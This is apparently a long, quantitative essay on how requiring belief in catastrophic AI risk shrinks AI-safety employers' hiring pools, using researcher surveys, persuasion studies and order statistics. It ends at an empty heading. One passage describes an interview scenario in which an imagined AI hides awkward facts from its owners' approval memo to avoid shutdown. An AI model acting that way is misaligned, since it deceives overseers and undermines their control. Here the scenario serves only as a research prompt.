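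Resigning is a much bigger sacrifice than signing a statement, since it means giving up a salary that few other employers can match. Hubinger kept his job, but he publicly criticised his own company's readiness weeks before it planned to sell shares to the public. He and the man who resigned very probably believe what they said. Some people took Hubinger's post for a marketing stunt, on the theory that frightening technology sounds valuable, but that would be a strange way to advertise a company, and marketing is an even less likely explanation for a resignation.

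Both had also signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July, but a reader of that list couldn't tell them apart from colleagues who support contingency planning and put the risk at 1%.

Axios set Hubinger's estimate beside those of other well-known people, but they were not all estimating the same thing. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has given a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction. Dario Amodei's 25% was for things going "really, really badly", which could include outcomes that humanity survives. Paul Christiano wrote that he expects a permanent loss of control if people build superintelligence "without more robust alignment". Getting an overall risk from that prediction also requires the chance that people do build it that way. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance of that, and an 80% chance of losing control if it happened, would get 8%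 from this route and could fall short of a 10% threshold. Hubinger's figure is the easiest to use, because if extinction within ten years is more than 10% likely, including later decades or permanent disempowerment can only raise the total.

These cases show that some people doing frontier safety research would pass a 10% threshold, but not how many, because the cases became news for being alarming. Every estimate in the Axios article is 10% or higher, and a researcher who put the risk at 0.1% and stayed in the job would not have drawn 110 million views. One resignation among Anthropic's 5,567 employees on LinkedIn is 0.02%, but that figure doesn't measure how many of them are worried.

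Suppose two companies each employ 5,000 researchers, and 500 at the first and 3,000 at the second put the risk above 10%. An employer with a 10% threshold could recruit from six times as many people at the second company. But either company could easily have one famous resignation and a few public warnings in a year, so a reader who saw only the news would have almost no way to tell which one had more of these researchers.

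People with similar fears also make opposite career choices. Coxon left Anthropic, Hubinger stayed, and Christiano joined OpenAI's board in the same week as the uproar. Whether a worried person resigns depends on where they think they can do the most good, their savings, and whether they have anywhere better to go. Resignations would therefore be a poor measure of belief even if the count included those that were never made public.

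### Thousands of applicants and empty places

Applications are much more common than resignations, and unlike opinion surveys, they show whether people want the work. Fellowships are the usual way in for researchers, and many accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of hiring evidence begun in late April 2026. Its author expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to graduate from technical programmes in 2026. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives an estimate of about 2,000 research fellows and 300 others.

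If every programme accepted 3% of applications, it would take 67,000 to 83,000 applications to produce that many graduates. Many people apply to several programmes, so the number of applicants would be far smaller, roughly 13,000 to 17,000 if each sent five applications. These figures are not counts of people who believe in AI risk, because a student may apply for the stipend, a famous mentor or a route into a frontier company. Many of the fellows are also too junior to be in the hiring pool for a senior post.

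Such low acceptance rates could mean that there are too few places, too few skilled applicants or too few who care about the risk. A shortage of places can't be the only problem, because many fellowships leave places empty rather than give them to applicants below their standard. Some rejected applicants may well be good enough, since reviewers with thousands of applications have little time for each, and even the best selection methods predict job performance only moderately well.

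The evidence for a shortage of skill is stronger, particularly at senior level. Programmes turn out many young researchers, but there are too few experienced people to supervise them, a complaint managers also made to MATS Research. Some safety jobs draw hundreds of applicants, but only a small fraction have what the employer wants. Those few tend to get several offers, according to 80,000 Hours, so an employer can still fail to hire anyone.

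One organisation's experience suggests that a lack of people who believe in AI risk is not the usual reason jobs are hard to fill. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, received thousands of applications for one round of its fellowship, but only a few qualified people applied for a job helping to run it, which was open at the same time. Both roles served the same mission, so a general shortage of people who care about AI risk can't explain the difference. Applicants wanted to do policy work themselves, and few had the experience or desire to organise it for others.

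Belief seems to matter more where employers also insist on experience. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that the market for senior operations posts mostly offers "well-aligned juniors or unaligned seniors". Suppose, for illustration, that 60 of 100 applicants care about the mission and 20 have run a large team. If the two qualities were unrelated, 12 people would have both. If nearly all the committed applicants are young, only two or three might. An employer could call this a shortage of experience or of belief, and dropping either requirement would end it. The paper's claim rests on anecdotes, though, and concerns operations staff rather than researchers.

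A shortage of fellowship places can also make belief in AI risk look rarer than it is. Fellowships are one of the main ways for newcomers to prove their commitment to employers, so a sincere applicant whom every programme rejects has less evidence of her commitment. A manager reading her CV a year later may think she has only just become interested.

### When believers apply more often

Complete records of why each applicant failed would settle some of this, but they would cover only people who applied. People who already worry about AI are more likely to apply to organisations known for worrying about it. This can make a belief requirement appear to exclude a much smaller share of researchers than a survey of the whole field would suggest.

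Suppose that 1,000 researchers could do a job and 400 of them would pass the employer's belief requirement. If 15% of the believers and 5% of the doubters apply, the employer gets 60 believers and 30 doubters, so the requirement removes a third of the applicants. Applying the survey figure of 40% directly to the applicants would have predicted a loss of 60%.

In general, if a share p of the field would pass and believers apply k times as often as doubters, the pass rate among applicants is

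kp ÷ (kp + 1 − p).

The table gives the result for four pass rates:

| Pass rate in the field | Believers apply 3 times as often | Believers apply 10 times as often |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 88% | 96% |
| 40% | 67% | 87% |
| 23% | 47% | 75% |
| 5% | 14% | 34% |

The top row roughly corresponds to a mild concern requirement, and the 40% row to a threshold of 10%. At a threshold of 25%, which about 23% of authors would meet, an employer would still lose more than half of its applicants even if believers were three times as likely to apply as others. Self-selection raises the pass rate least, in relative terms, for the weakest requirements, because most people meet those anyway. It nearly triples the pass rate for a priority requirement, but most applicants still fail.

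The threefold difference is an assumption. The Harvard event gives a rough idea of what is plausible, since the odds that an audience member put the risk at 40% or more were at least four times the odds for an author in the 2023 survey. But most people find it easier to attend a talk than to change jobs, and the audience were not machine learning researchers choosing an employer. The ratio must also vary between employers, because a famous company that pays well attracts plenty of doubters, while a small nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence probably attracts very few.

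### The people who never apply

An employer that rejects few applicants over a requirement may still lose many candidates because of it. In the example, 570 of the 600 doubters never applied. If none of them would have wanted the job under any conditions, they were never in the hiring pool, and the employer is right to count only the 30 it turned away. But the employer also lost any who stayed away because they had read the requirement, and its records don't include them.

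Suppose the 90 applicants in the example are the people who would apply if the advertisement said nothing about belief. The employer then adds a line asking for deep concern about catastrophic AI risk. Twenty of the 30 doubters and six of the 60 believers decide not to apply. The six believers may put the risk at 3% and assume the employer wants people who say 30%.

| | Believers | Doubters | Total |
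| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Would apply if the advertisement didn't mention belief | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| Apply after reading the requirement | 54 | 10 | 64 |
| Pass the requirement | 54 | 0 | 54 |

The employer's records show 64 applicants, 10 of whom were rejected for lack of belief, a loss of 16%. The real loss is 36 people out of 90, or 40%, because another 26 did not apply. If the advertisement had put off all 30 doubters, the employer would have rejected nobody for lack of belief and might have concluded that its requirement had not shrunk its hiring pool.

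The wording could also attract people. A worried engineer who would normally ignore a small nonprofit might apply because the advertisement describes her own concern. Ten extra believers like her would reduce the loss in the example from 36 people to 26. Employers that encourage people to apply without meeting every qualification, as Anthropic and ControlAI do, may also win back some of the believers who underrate themselves.

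An employer that gets hundreds of applications for each post could measure the effect directly. It could write two advertisements for the same job, one that states the requirement and one that doesn't, and send each to a random half of the researchers it contacts. If it gave every applicant the same skills test, the difference in the number who passed would show how many capable people the wording attracted or drove away.

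## Studies of how researchers' beliefs change

An employer that tests belief on the day of hiring excludes some people who would have passed a few months into the job. It also hires some believers who will later change their minds. Let p be the pass rate at hiring, c the share of non-believers who come to believe over some period, and d the share of believers who stop. The pass rate at the end of the period is then

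p + c(1 − p) − d·p.

Suppose an employer hires 100 researchers without asking whether they believe in AI risk, and 40 of them do. If 20% of the 60 doubters come to believe within six months and 5% of the 40 believers stop, 12 people gain the belief and 2 lose it, so the number of believers rises to 50. Requiring belief on the first day would have excluded all 60 doubters, including the 12 who would have met the requirement six months later.

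The 40% is close to the likely pass rate for published authors at a 10% threshold, but the other two values are invented. With p at 40%, the pass rate rises only if c is more than two thirds of d. Under a priority requirement that 5% of researchers meet, c only has to be more than a nineteenth of d, because far more people could start believing than could stop. Nobody seems to have measured c or d among new staff at a safety organisation, but a few studies have measured something similar.

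### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a public talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. He spent 13 minutes summarising the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that models trained on human writing may be better placed to understand human goals. The audience then asked questions for 13 minutes.

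Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. They used the general question from the AI Impacts survey but told people to assume that AI companies would carry on largely unimpeded. They received answers from 129 people beforehand and 113 afterwards, and could match the before and after answers for 89 people.

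The median answer moved from the 40% to 60% range into the 60% to 80% range. That sounds like a jump of 20 points, but the mean, calculated from the middle of each range, rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (54 of the 89) chose the same range both times, while 29 moved up and six moved down. Those who had heard least about the subject moved most:

| Heard about AI risk before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
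| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

These results give rough values of c and d for one threshold. Before the talk, 57% of the audience (51 people) put the risk at 40% or more, and afterwards 65% (58 people) did. At least seven of the 38 people who started below that threshold must have risen to it or above. If all six people who lowered their estimates fell below it, 13 must have moved the other way. So c was between 18% and 34%, and d was at most 12%.

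An employer can't apply those values to typical researchers. The audience already put the risk at about 50%, ten times the median among published authors, and only eight of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers in any subject. A person at 50% passes a 10% threshold before the talk, so much of the movement was probably among people an employer would have accepted anyway. Someone at 1% may doubt that AI will ever be capable enough to be dangerous, and an argument that moves another person from 50% to 70% might not address that doubt.

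Agreement had even less room to rise on a question closer to a requirement that candidates be concerned about AI risk. Before the talk, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 96% agreed afterwards.

Newcomers' views shifted more, which is more encouraging for an employer because many machine learning researchers are new to these arguments. Field's link between familiarity and concern is also encouraging, though the people at Harvard who knew more did not start out more worried.

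The study also had no comparison group. Kestin and Soares could have asked similar volunteers the same questions before and after an unrelated lecture, such as one on astronomy, and subtracted any change in those answers from the change they measured. Without that comparison, part of the increase could have come from answering twice or from wanting to agree with the speaker, although the answers were anonymous. People answered again the same evening, so nobody knows how many still held their new view a week later.

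### Interviews with 97 researchers

In *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, Vael Gates describes the results of an older set of interviews with a relevant group and a much longer wait before the follow-up. Gates spoke with 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in February and March 2022, months before the launch of ChatGPT. All but five had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML.

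Gates put two arguments to the researchers, using an imaginary AI that runs a company. In the first, a version of the alignment problem, the owners tell the AI to maximise profit without exploiting people or causing side effects, but nobody knows how to translate these instructions fully into mathematics. In the second, a case of instrumental convergence, the AI notices that its plans fail whenever people shut it down, so it leaves awkward facts out of the memo it sends them for approval. After each argument, Gates asked what the researcher thought of it.

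Of the 95 who responded to the first argument, 55 (58%) said at some point that it was valid. For the second it was 55 of 91 (60%). Fewer than half accepted both. These counts overstate agreement, because they include anyone who accepted an argument at any point in the conversation, and at least 18 people both accepted and rejected the first one. People can also accept an argument without worrying about its conclusion. Seventeen people said misuse of AI was a bigger problem.

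Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. Of those, 42 (51%) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had led them to do something new at work.

The 51% doesn't measure c, because the email didn't ask which way beliefs had changed. A researcher who came away with better reasons for dismissing the risk could truthfully say yes, and those who had rejected the first argument reported a lasting effect at least as often as those who had accepted it. Some may also have said yes to be polite to their interviewer. Answers given during the interviews might be a better guide. Of the 58 people who answered a question about whether they had changed their mind about anything, 24 (41%) said they had. But Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unmoved, so the share of all 97 may be nearer 25%, and even that includes changes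 of mind about any subject.

None of the 12 who did something new at work had said in the interview that they were interested in alignment research. Thirteen others had said they might be interested, and none of the 11 who answered the email had done anything new at work. With numbers this small, that would happen by chance about one time in six, but it is still a reason for employers not to assume that people who express interest will act on it. When Gates asked about starting alignment research, people wanted to know which projects were close to their existing work and skills, so a doubter with a suitable project might move into the field sooner than a believer without one.

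It is also hard to predict which doubters will change their minds. Gates found that neither sympathy for the arguments nor the date by which a researcher expected AGI predicted whether the interview would have a lasting effect. Saying "yes, I changed my mind" did predict it (correlation 0.49). A hiring manager could end a long technical discussion by asking whether the candidate had changed their mind, though a candidate who wants the job has an obvious reason to say yes.

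### Short readings

Unlike a reading, a conversation lets a researcher raise objections. In *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling*, 28 machine learning researchers rated a set of readings on how much they liked and agreed with them and how informative they were. They preferred technical pieces by people in their own field, rating Jacob Steinhardt's *More is Different for AI* highest, and tended not to like the more philosophical ones. The ranking combines all three ratings, so it is useful for choosing a reading list but not for estimating c, since a researcher can enjoy and learn from a piece without changing her mind.

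Field's 2025 survey came closer to testing an argument on a technical audience. It included a short reading, which barely changed respondents' views. That might mean researchers are hard to persuade, or only that a few paragraphs in the middle of a questionnaire are a weak way to persuade them. Months of working on safety problems with people who take them seriously would influence researchers much more, for better or worse, so c could be far higher on the job than after a short reading.

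### Opinion from 2016 to 2023

The AI Impacts surveys can show whether events have changed researchers' minds where arguments haven't. AI Impacts keeps its questions almost identical across surveys so it can compare the answers.

Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, researchers came to expect much faster progress in AI, but their views on its risks changed little. In 2022, researchers as a group gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2060. A year later, Grace and colleagues found that this date had moved 13 years closer, to 2047, after moving by only one year in the previous six. The typical risk estimate stayed at 5%. The share of researchers who said that concerns about future risks from AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research fell slightly, from 59% to 55%.

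This is limited evidence that researchers' views on risk are stubborn, because the questions weren't well suited to detecting a change. Neither the outcome question nor the general question sets a deadline. A researcher who thinks high-level machine intelligence has a 5% chance of destroying humanity whenever it arrives can expect it 13 years sooner and still answer 5%. Answers to the hundred-year question should change if the expected date moves closer, but that question was new in 2023, so there were no earlier answers to compare. Still, having less time to prepare is a reason to worry more, and few respondents seem to have reasoned that way.

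The surveys also reached a different sample each time, so they measure only the net change. If a tenth of researchers had become believers while another tenth stopped believing, the pass rate would have stayed the same. The one large change was in the share giving at least 10% on the outcome question, which fell from 48% to 38%. If that was a real change of mind in the same population, at least a fifth of those who would have passed in 2022 would have failed a year later. The change in question order could also have caused the drop, but an employer can't safely assume that d is close to zero.

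Researchers' hope about AI has declined more clearly than their fear has grown. Their median estimate of the chance of an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and stayed there in 2023, while the median for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in all three surveys. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, but it also came before the events most likely to have changed researchers' opinions.

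### Signs of change in 2026

Some prominent people have become more worried. In September, Paul Christiano said he now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). The survey Sandle reported in November found a majority for slowing or stopping frontier development. This may mean that ordinary researchers have become more worried too, but a single survey can't show a change.

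The best recent evidence comes from a panel that answered the same question twice. Forecasting Research's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports how much AI experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with strong forecasting records, expected AI to affect society by 2040. They answered in the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, using a scale where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among the 264 who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Only 15% of the 264 rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one, and these changes mostly offset each other in the averages.

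The question was about the size of AI's impact, which could be good or bad, so c and d can't be taken from these figures. The panel's next survey, reported in Forecasting Research's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), included a question about danger. The median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid.

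Those two answers suggest how news of rapid progress could change a pass rate without any new argument about risk. If an expert holds both medians and thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance, her overall estimate is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%, ignoring the possibility of progress at a middling pace. If she later raises that chance to 60%, her estimate becomes 6.8%, which would pass a 5% threshold but not a 10% one. Real experts may not update so neatly. The panel saw the two scenarios side by side, which invites people to give different answers, and the AI Impacts respondents brought their dates forward without raising their estimates.

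### Measuring the change on the job

Forecasting Research could measure c and d by asking the same experts about catastrophe again in 2027 and counting how many had crossed a threshold in each direction. But the results would describe a panel that includes economists and policy researchers, few of whom will have spent the year working on AI safety.

A study of new staff would be more useful to an employer. An outside researcher could ask new hires how probable they think the risk is, once after they sign a contract, when a low answer could no longer lose them the job, and again six months later. The answers would have to be anonymous, because employees of an organisation known for its fears about AI have a reason to profess belief. Applicants who narrowly missed an offer could be the comparison group, since they would have seen the same news without doing the work. Anthropic's four-month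 fellowship would suit a shorter version of the study.

Such a study would also have to track people who left. In the example at the start, the employer had 50 believers and 50 doubters after six months. If ten of the doubters had resigned because the work seemed pointless to them, the pass rate among those who remained would be 50 out of 90, or 56%, and the employer might wrongly attribute the increase to persuasion.

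## Calculating the loss: from a share of researchers to actual hires

An employer can turn a pass rate into a number of people by multiplying it by the size of a specific population. The best-documented population is the 18,459 authors with working email addresses whom Grace and colleagues contacted in 2023.

### How many authors would pass

| Requirement | Pass rate among respondents | Working estimate for all authors | Range | Authors who pass (range) |
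| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concern | 70% | 64% | 40% to 77% | 11,800 (7,400 to 14,200) |
| Threshold of 5% | 60% | 53% | 43% to 60% | 9,800 (7,900 to 11,100) |
| Threshold of 10% | 47% | 40% | 26% to 51% | 7,400 (4,800 to 9,400) |
| Threshold of 25% | 23% | 18% | 6% to 25% | 3,300 (1,100 to 4,600) |
| Threshold of 50% | 13% | 10% | 2% to 13% | 1,800 (400 to 2,400) |
| Priority | 5% | 5% | 3% to 12% | 900 (600 to 2,200) |

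The working estimates allow for people who didn't reply. At a 10% threshold, lowering the pass rate from 47% to the more likely 40% multiplies the odds of passing by about 0.75, and the table uses the same multiplier for the other thresholds and for the concern requirement. The priority figure comes from the London survey. It stays at 5% because that survey had no comparable check on nonrespondents.

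For the concern and probability requirements, the low end of each range uses the question with the lowest pass rate and assumes that nonrespondents had half the odds of passing that respondents did. The high end is the highest share the published results support, with no correction. For the priority requirement, the low end is the 3% who named existential risk, and the high end is the 12% who gave any answer that might count.

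The concern row depends on how much concern the employer requires. Its high end is the 77% of Field's respondents who agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. A stricter requirement could give a much lower figure. Grace and colleagues asked how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserves over the next thirty years, including one in which a powerful AI system with badly set goals causes a catastrophe. For each scenario, more than 30% of respondents thought it deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. The share was highest, at 86%, for the spread of false information.

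The 50% row is the least certain, because the 13% comes from a reconstructed set of answers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of the 1,321 answers to the general question ran from 0% to 70%. At least 5% of respondents must therefore have answered 70% or more, so a 50% threshold on that question would keep at least that share. The low end of the row starts from the 3% of AI Impacts' 2016 respondents who met the 50% threshold on the outcome question, because the mean answer in 2023 was back at its 2016 level. An employer that needs exact shares can calculate them from the anonymised answers that Grace and colleagues have published.

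Asking AI models instead of researchers would not work. Kauk put the general question to 241 language models. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. An employer that relied on these answers would conclude that hardly any researchers pass a 25% threshold, when almost a fifth of authors probably do.

An employer could relax the priority requirement slightly by accepting people who have a danger like loss of control among their top three worries. It might then keep about one in five people instead of one in twenty. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose, from 24 kinds of risk, the three that most concerned them for the years 2025 to 2030. At most 26.8% chose any one risk, and 21.6% chose "dangerous capabilities", perhaps the closest of the five most popular categories to loss of control. The comparison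 is loose because the question covered only five years, and a person may expect extinction later than that.

### From believers to candidates

About 7,400 authors would pass a 10% threshold, which is probably more people than the whole AI safety field employs. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent*, a forum post about recruiting people in mid-career, puts the number working on existential risk from AI at 1,100 to a few thousand. Most of the 7,400 evidently have other jobs, so the employer also has to consider who would change jobs.

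The post explains that many wouldn't because most fellowships are designed for beginners, and someone established would have to leave a job, take a large pay cut and spend three months on a programme with no promise of work afterwards. One commenter replied that this may be good because it selects for really committed people, but conceded that family obligations stop some people however committed they are.

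Suppose that 5% of the 18,459 authors, or 923 people, would consider the job. It is tempting to multiply by the 40% who pass a 10% threshold and get 369. That is correct only if willingness and belief are independent, meaning that believers are exactly as likely as doubters to want the job. In general,

number left = N × P(passes) × P(willing | passes),

and the last term is the willingness of believers, which may differ from the 5% for everyone. If believers are three times as willing as doubters, they make up two thirds of the 923, and 615 remain. But if they are half as willing, perhaps because the employer builds the systems they fear, only 231 remain. Logic alone would allow any number from 0 to 923.

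Suppose one author in ten also has the experience the employer wants. Then about 92 people are both experienced and willing (18,459 × 10% × 5%), and about 37 of them (40%) pass the belief requirement. If experienced people are only half as willing as the average author, as the forum post's account of pay cuts suggests, the 92 falls to 46, of whom 18 pass. An employer drawing on a field of thousands can therefore be choosing from fewer than 100 people, so the calculations below start from a pool of 100. They also assume that belief is unrelated to ability, because the surveys show no clear link.

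### Making one hire

A requirement that removes half the pool doesn't make the person hired half as good. Suppose ability follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and measure it in standard deviations from the average candidate. About two thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average, and about one in 44 stands more than two above it. If the employer can identify the best person, the expected ability of its hire is:

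| Pool | Expected ability of the best person |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 50 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 0.85 |

Losing 50 of the 100 candidates reduces the best candidate's lead over the average by 0.26 standard deviations, or about a tenth. Losing 97 reduces it by about two thirds.

These numbers are order statistics, the values expected for the best, second best and so on in a random sample. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives an exact formula for any position. For the best of n people it becomes

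E(n) = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx,

where φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at ability x and Φ(x) is the share of people below x. Any one candidate has ability x with density φ(x), and is the best only if the other n − 1 all fall below x, which has probability Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹. The n in front is there because any of the n candidates could be the best.

The integral needs a computer, but a pocket calculator is enough for the approximation that Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, provide:

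E(n) ≈ (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴.

It gives 2.50 for 100 people, 2.25 for 50 and 0.85 for 3. CBU statistics Wiki's *FAQ/eorder* confirms that 0.85 is the exact value for 3 people and shows that a cruder approximation gives 0.82.

The loss is small because the best person often passes the requirement, and when she doesn't, someone nearly as good usually does. If half the pool would pass, the best of the 100 has a 50% chance of passing, in which case the employer loses nothing. If she fails, the second best, whose ability is about 2.15, has a 50% chance of passing, and so on down the list. Multiplying each person's ability by the chance that the employer hires them, then adding the results, gives 2.25 again.

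The approximation contains a double logarithm because the bell curve thins out quickly. About one person in 50 is more than 2.05 standard deviations above the average, and about one in 100 is more than 2.33 above it. Doubling the pool therefore moves the best person only a little further above the average.

The same pass rate hurts a small employer more than a large one. At 40%, a pool of 1,000 shrinks to 400, and the best person's expected ability falls by less than 0.3 standard deviations. The drop is 0.35 when a pool of 100 shrinks to 40, and 0.51 when a pool of 10 shrinks to 4. A small nonprofit with few applicants therefore loses more from a given requirement than a famous company does, unless self-selection has already filled its pool with people who believe in AI risk.

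### Making twenty hires

An employer that needs 20 people can't rely on a few outstanding candidates, so the selection ratio matters. This is the number of hires divided by the number of candidates. Hiring 20 people from a pool of 100 gives a ratio of 0.2. If a requirement removes half the pool, the ratio rises to 0.4, and if it removes three quarters, the ratio rises to 0.8, which means the employer has to hire four of every five people left.

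In a large pool, the average ability of the top share s is

φ(z) ÷ s,

where z is the ability that separates the top share from the rest. For the top fifth, z is 0.84, the curve's height there is 0.28, and the average is 0.28 ÷ 0.2 = 1.40. The top two fifths average 0.97 and the top four fifths average 0.35. So halving the pool costs 0.43 per hire, compared with 0.26 when the employer hires one person, and leaving only 25 candidates costs 1.05.

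The formula slightly flatters small pools, where the very best people are fewer than the smooth curve implies. A manual page on RDocumentation, a library of guides to the statistical language R, gives an approximation that works for each rank separately. With its standard setting, the rth best of n people stands at about

−Φ⁻¹((r − 0.375) ÷ (n + 0.25)),

where Φ⁻¹ turns a share of people into a position on the curve. Averaging the first twenty ranks gives 1.39 for a pool of 100, 0.95 for 50 and 0.34 for 25.

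The next table applies both calculations to the working pass rates, starting from 100 willing and qualified people each time.

| Requirement | People left | Best one | Average of best twenty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100 | 2.51 | 1.39 |
| Concern | 64 | 2.34 | 1.12 |
| Threshold of 5% | 53 | 2.27 | 0.99 |
| Threshold of 10% | 40 | 2.16 | 0.78 |
| Threshold of 25% | 18 | 1.82 | two posts empty |
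| Threshold of 50% | 10 | 1.54 | ten posts empty |
| Priority | 5 | 1.16 | fifteen posts empty |

An employer with one post to fill can still hire someone well above average, even under the priority requirement. With twenty posts, a 10% threshold makes the average hire about 0.6 standard deviations less able. At a 25% threshold, only 18 people pass, so the employer has to hire all of them and leave two posts empty. The hires' average ability is then the same as the original pool's.

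### Imperfect tests of skill

So far the calculation has assumed that the employer knows exactly how able each candidate is. In practice, interviews and work tests only partly predict job performance. Psychologists call the correlation between a test score and later performance the test's validity. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, a review of research on hiring methods, stresses that a method's validity varies considerably from one workplace to another, so an employer should try several values for validity in the calculation.

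If scores and ability both follow a normal distribution, a candidate whose score is x standard deviations above the average has an expected ability of r × x, where r is the validity. Every figure in the last table is therefore multiplied by r. With a validity of 0.4, a respectable result for a single method, the best scorer among 100 people has an expected ability of 1.00 instead of 2.51, and the best scorer among 40 has 0.86. A 10% threshold then lowers the expected ability of the hire by 0.14 when the employer hires one person, and by 0.24 per person when it hires twenty.

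A belief requirement therefore lowers the quality of hires less when the employer is bad at recognising talent. If the employer's tests were worthless, choosing from 100 people would be no better than choosing from 40, and the requirement would not lower quality at all as long as enough people met it to fill the posts. The managers who told MATS Research they wanted "research taste" may be close to this position, because taste is hard to test.

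Researchers' output could be more skewed than a bell curve, which would make the loss larger. If each extra standard deviation of ability doubled a researcher's output, then with perfect tests a 10% threshold would reduce the output of a single hire by about a fifth and the combined output of twenty hires by about a third.

### Interviews that misread belief

An employer can't see what a candidate believes either. Suppose 40 of 100 candidates meet a 10% threshold. The interviewer recognises 90% of those 40, but also accepts 30% of the other 60 because they exaggerated or the interviewer misunderstood them. These error rates are invented, since no employer seems to have published any. The interviewer would accept 36 candidates who meet the threshold and 18 who don't, so a third of the 54 accepted would not hold the belief.

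With pass rate p, a share a of believers recognised and a share f of doubters wrongly accepted, the true believers among those accepted are

a·p ÷ (a·p + f(1 − p)).

The employer has raised the share of believers in its pool from 40% to 67% by rejecting 46 candidates, four of whom were believers. It loses less skill than it would with a perfectly accurate interviewer, because it chooses from 54 people instead of 40, but a third of those 54 are not believers.

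A manager who notices that a third of recruits don't hold the belief may want to raise the threshold. Suppose the manager raises it to 25%, which 18 of the 100 truly meet, and the interviewer makes errors at the same rates as before.

| True risk probability | Candidates | Accepted at a 10% threshold | Accepted at a 25% threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% or more | 18 | 16 | 16 |
| 10% up to 25% | 22 | 20 | 7 |
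| Below 10% | 60 | 18 | 18 |
| Total | 100 | 54 | 41 |

The higher threshold excludes 13 more people and adds no strong believers. All 13 put the risk between 10% and 25%, and the employer would have welcomed them under the old rule. The 18 doubters still get through, because someone willing to claim 15% can just as easily claim 30%. As a result, the share of accepted candidates who truly put the risk at 10% or more falls from 67% to 56%.

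This result depends on the exaggerators raising their answers to meet the 25% threshold. Given the answers Kauk collected, a candidate who asks a chatbot what to say will probably get a figure near 10%, and would fail until candidates learned that the threshold was higher. But even if the higher threshold screened out a third of the doubters who had been passing, 12 would remain, and the share at 10% or more would only return to about 66%.

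Improving the interview works much better. If the employer kept the 10% threshold but wrongly accepted only 10% of doubters instead of 30%, it would accept 42 people, 36 believers and six doubters. That is almost as few as under the harder threshold, but 86% of them would hold the belief. All the extra people turned away would be doubters.

### Which input matters most

In the base case, an employer hires ten people from 100 using perfect tests of skill and belief, with a 10% threshold that 40% of candidates pass. Requiring belief lowers the average ability of its hires by 0.49 standard deviations, from 1.73 to 1.24. The table changes one input at a time to show where better information would help. Losses are calculated before rounding.

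| Input | Milder assumption | Harsher assumption | Loss per hire |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold | 5%, 53 people left | 25%, 18 left | 0.33 to 1.05 |
| Self-selection | Believers three times as likely to apply, 67 left | Half as likely, 25 left | 0.20 to 0.79 |
| Number of hires | One | Twenty | 0.35 to 0.60 |
| Nonresponse | No correction, 47 left | Half the odds, 33 left | 0.39 to 0.61 |
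| Question wording | Loss of control, 44 left | "Extremely bad" outcome, 32 left | 0.43 to 0.63 |

The threshold affects the loss most, and it is the only input an employer can choose. At a threshold of 50%, the employer would have to hire all ten people who passed, and the loss would reach 1.73.

Self-selection comes second. The surveys can't measure it because they covered people who had not applied for anything, but an employer can estimate it by sending its own applicants an anonymous questionnaire. If a safety organisation finds that two thirds of its applicants pass, it needn't worry much about whether the rate among all authors is 33% or 47%. However, the 0.20 still leaves out people whom the advertisement discouraged from applying.

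Nonresponse and question wording each change the loss by only about 0.2, although most of the argument about the AI Impacts surveys has been about them. Their effect grows with the threshold. At a threshold of 25%, the outcome question would leave about 8 of the 100 candidates and the general question about 18, so whether the employer can fill ten posts depends on the wording.

The table gives losses per person, which understates the importance of the number of hires. Added up over everyone hired, the loss is 0.35 standard deviations for one post and about 12 for twenty. For an employer interested in a team's total output, how fast it plans to grow probably matters more than anything in the surveys. All of these figures scale with test validity. At a validity of 0.4, the base-case loss is about 0.2, and no loss in the table is above 0.42.

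### How much better believers would have to be

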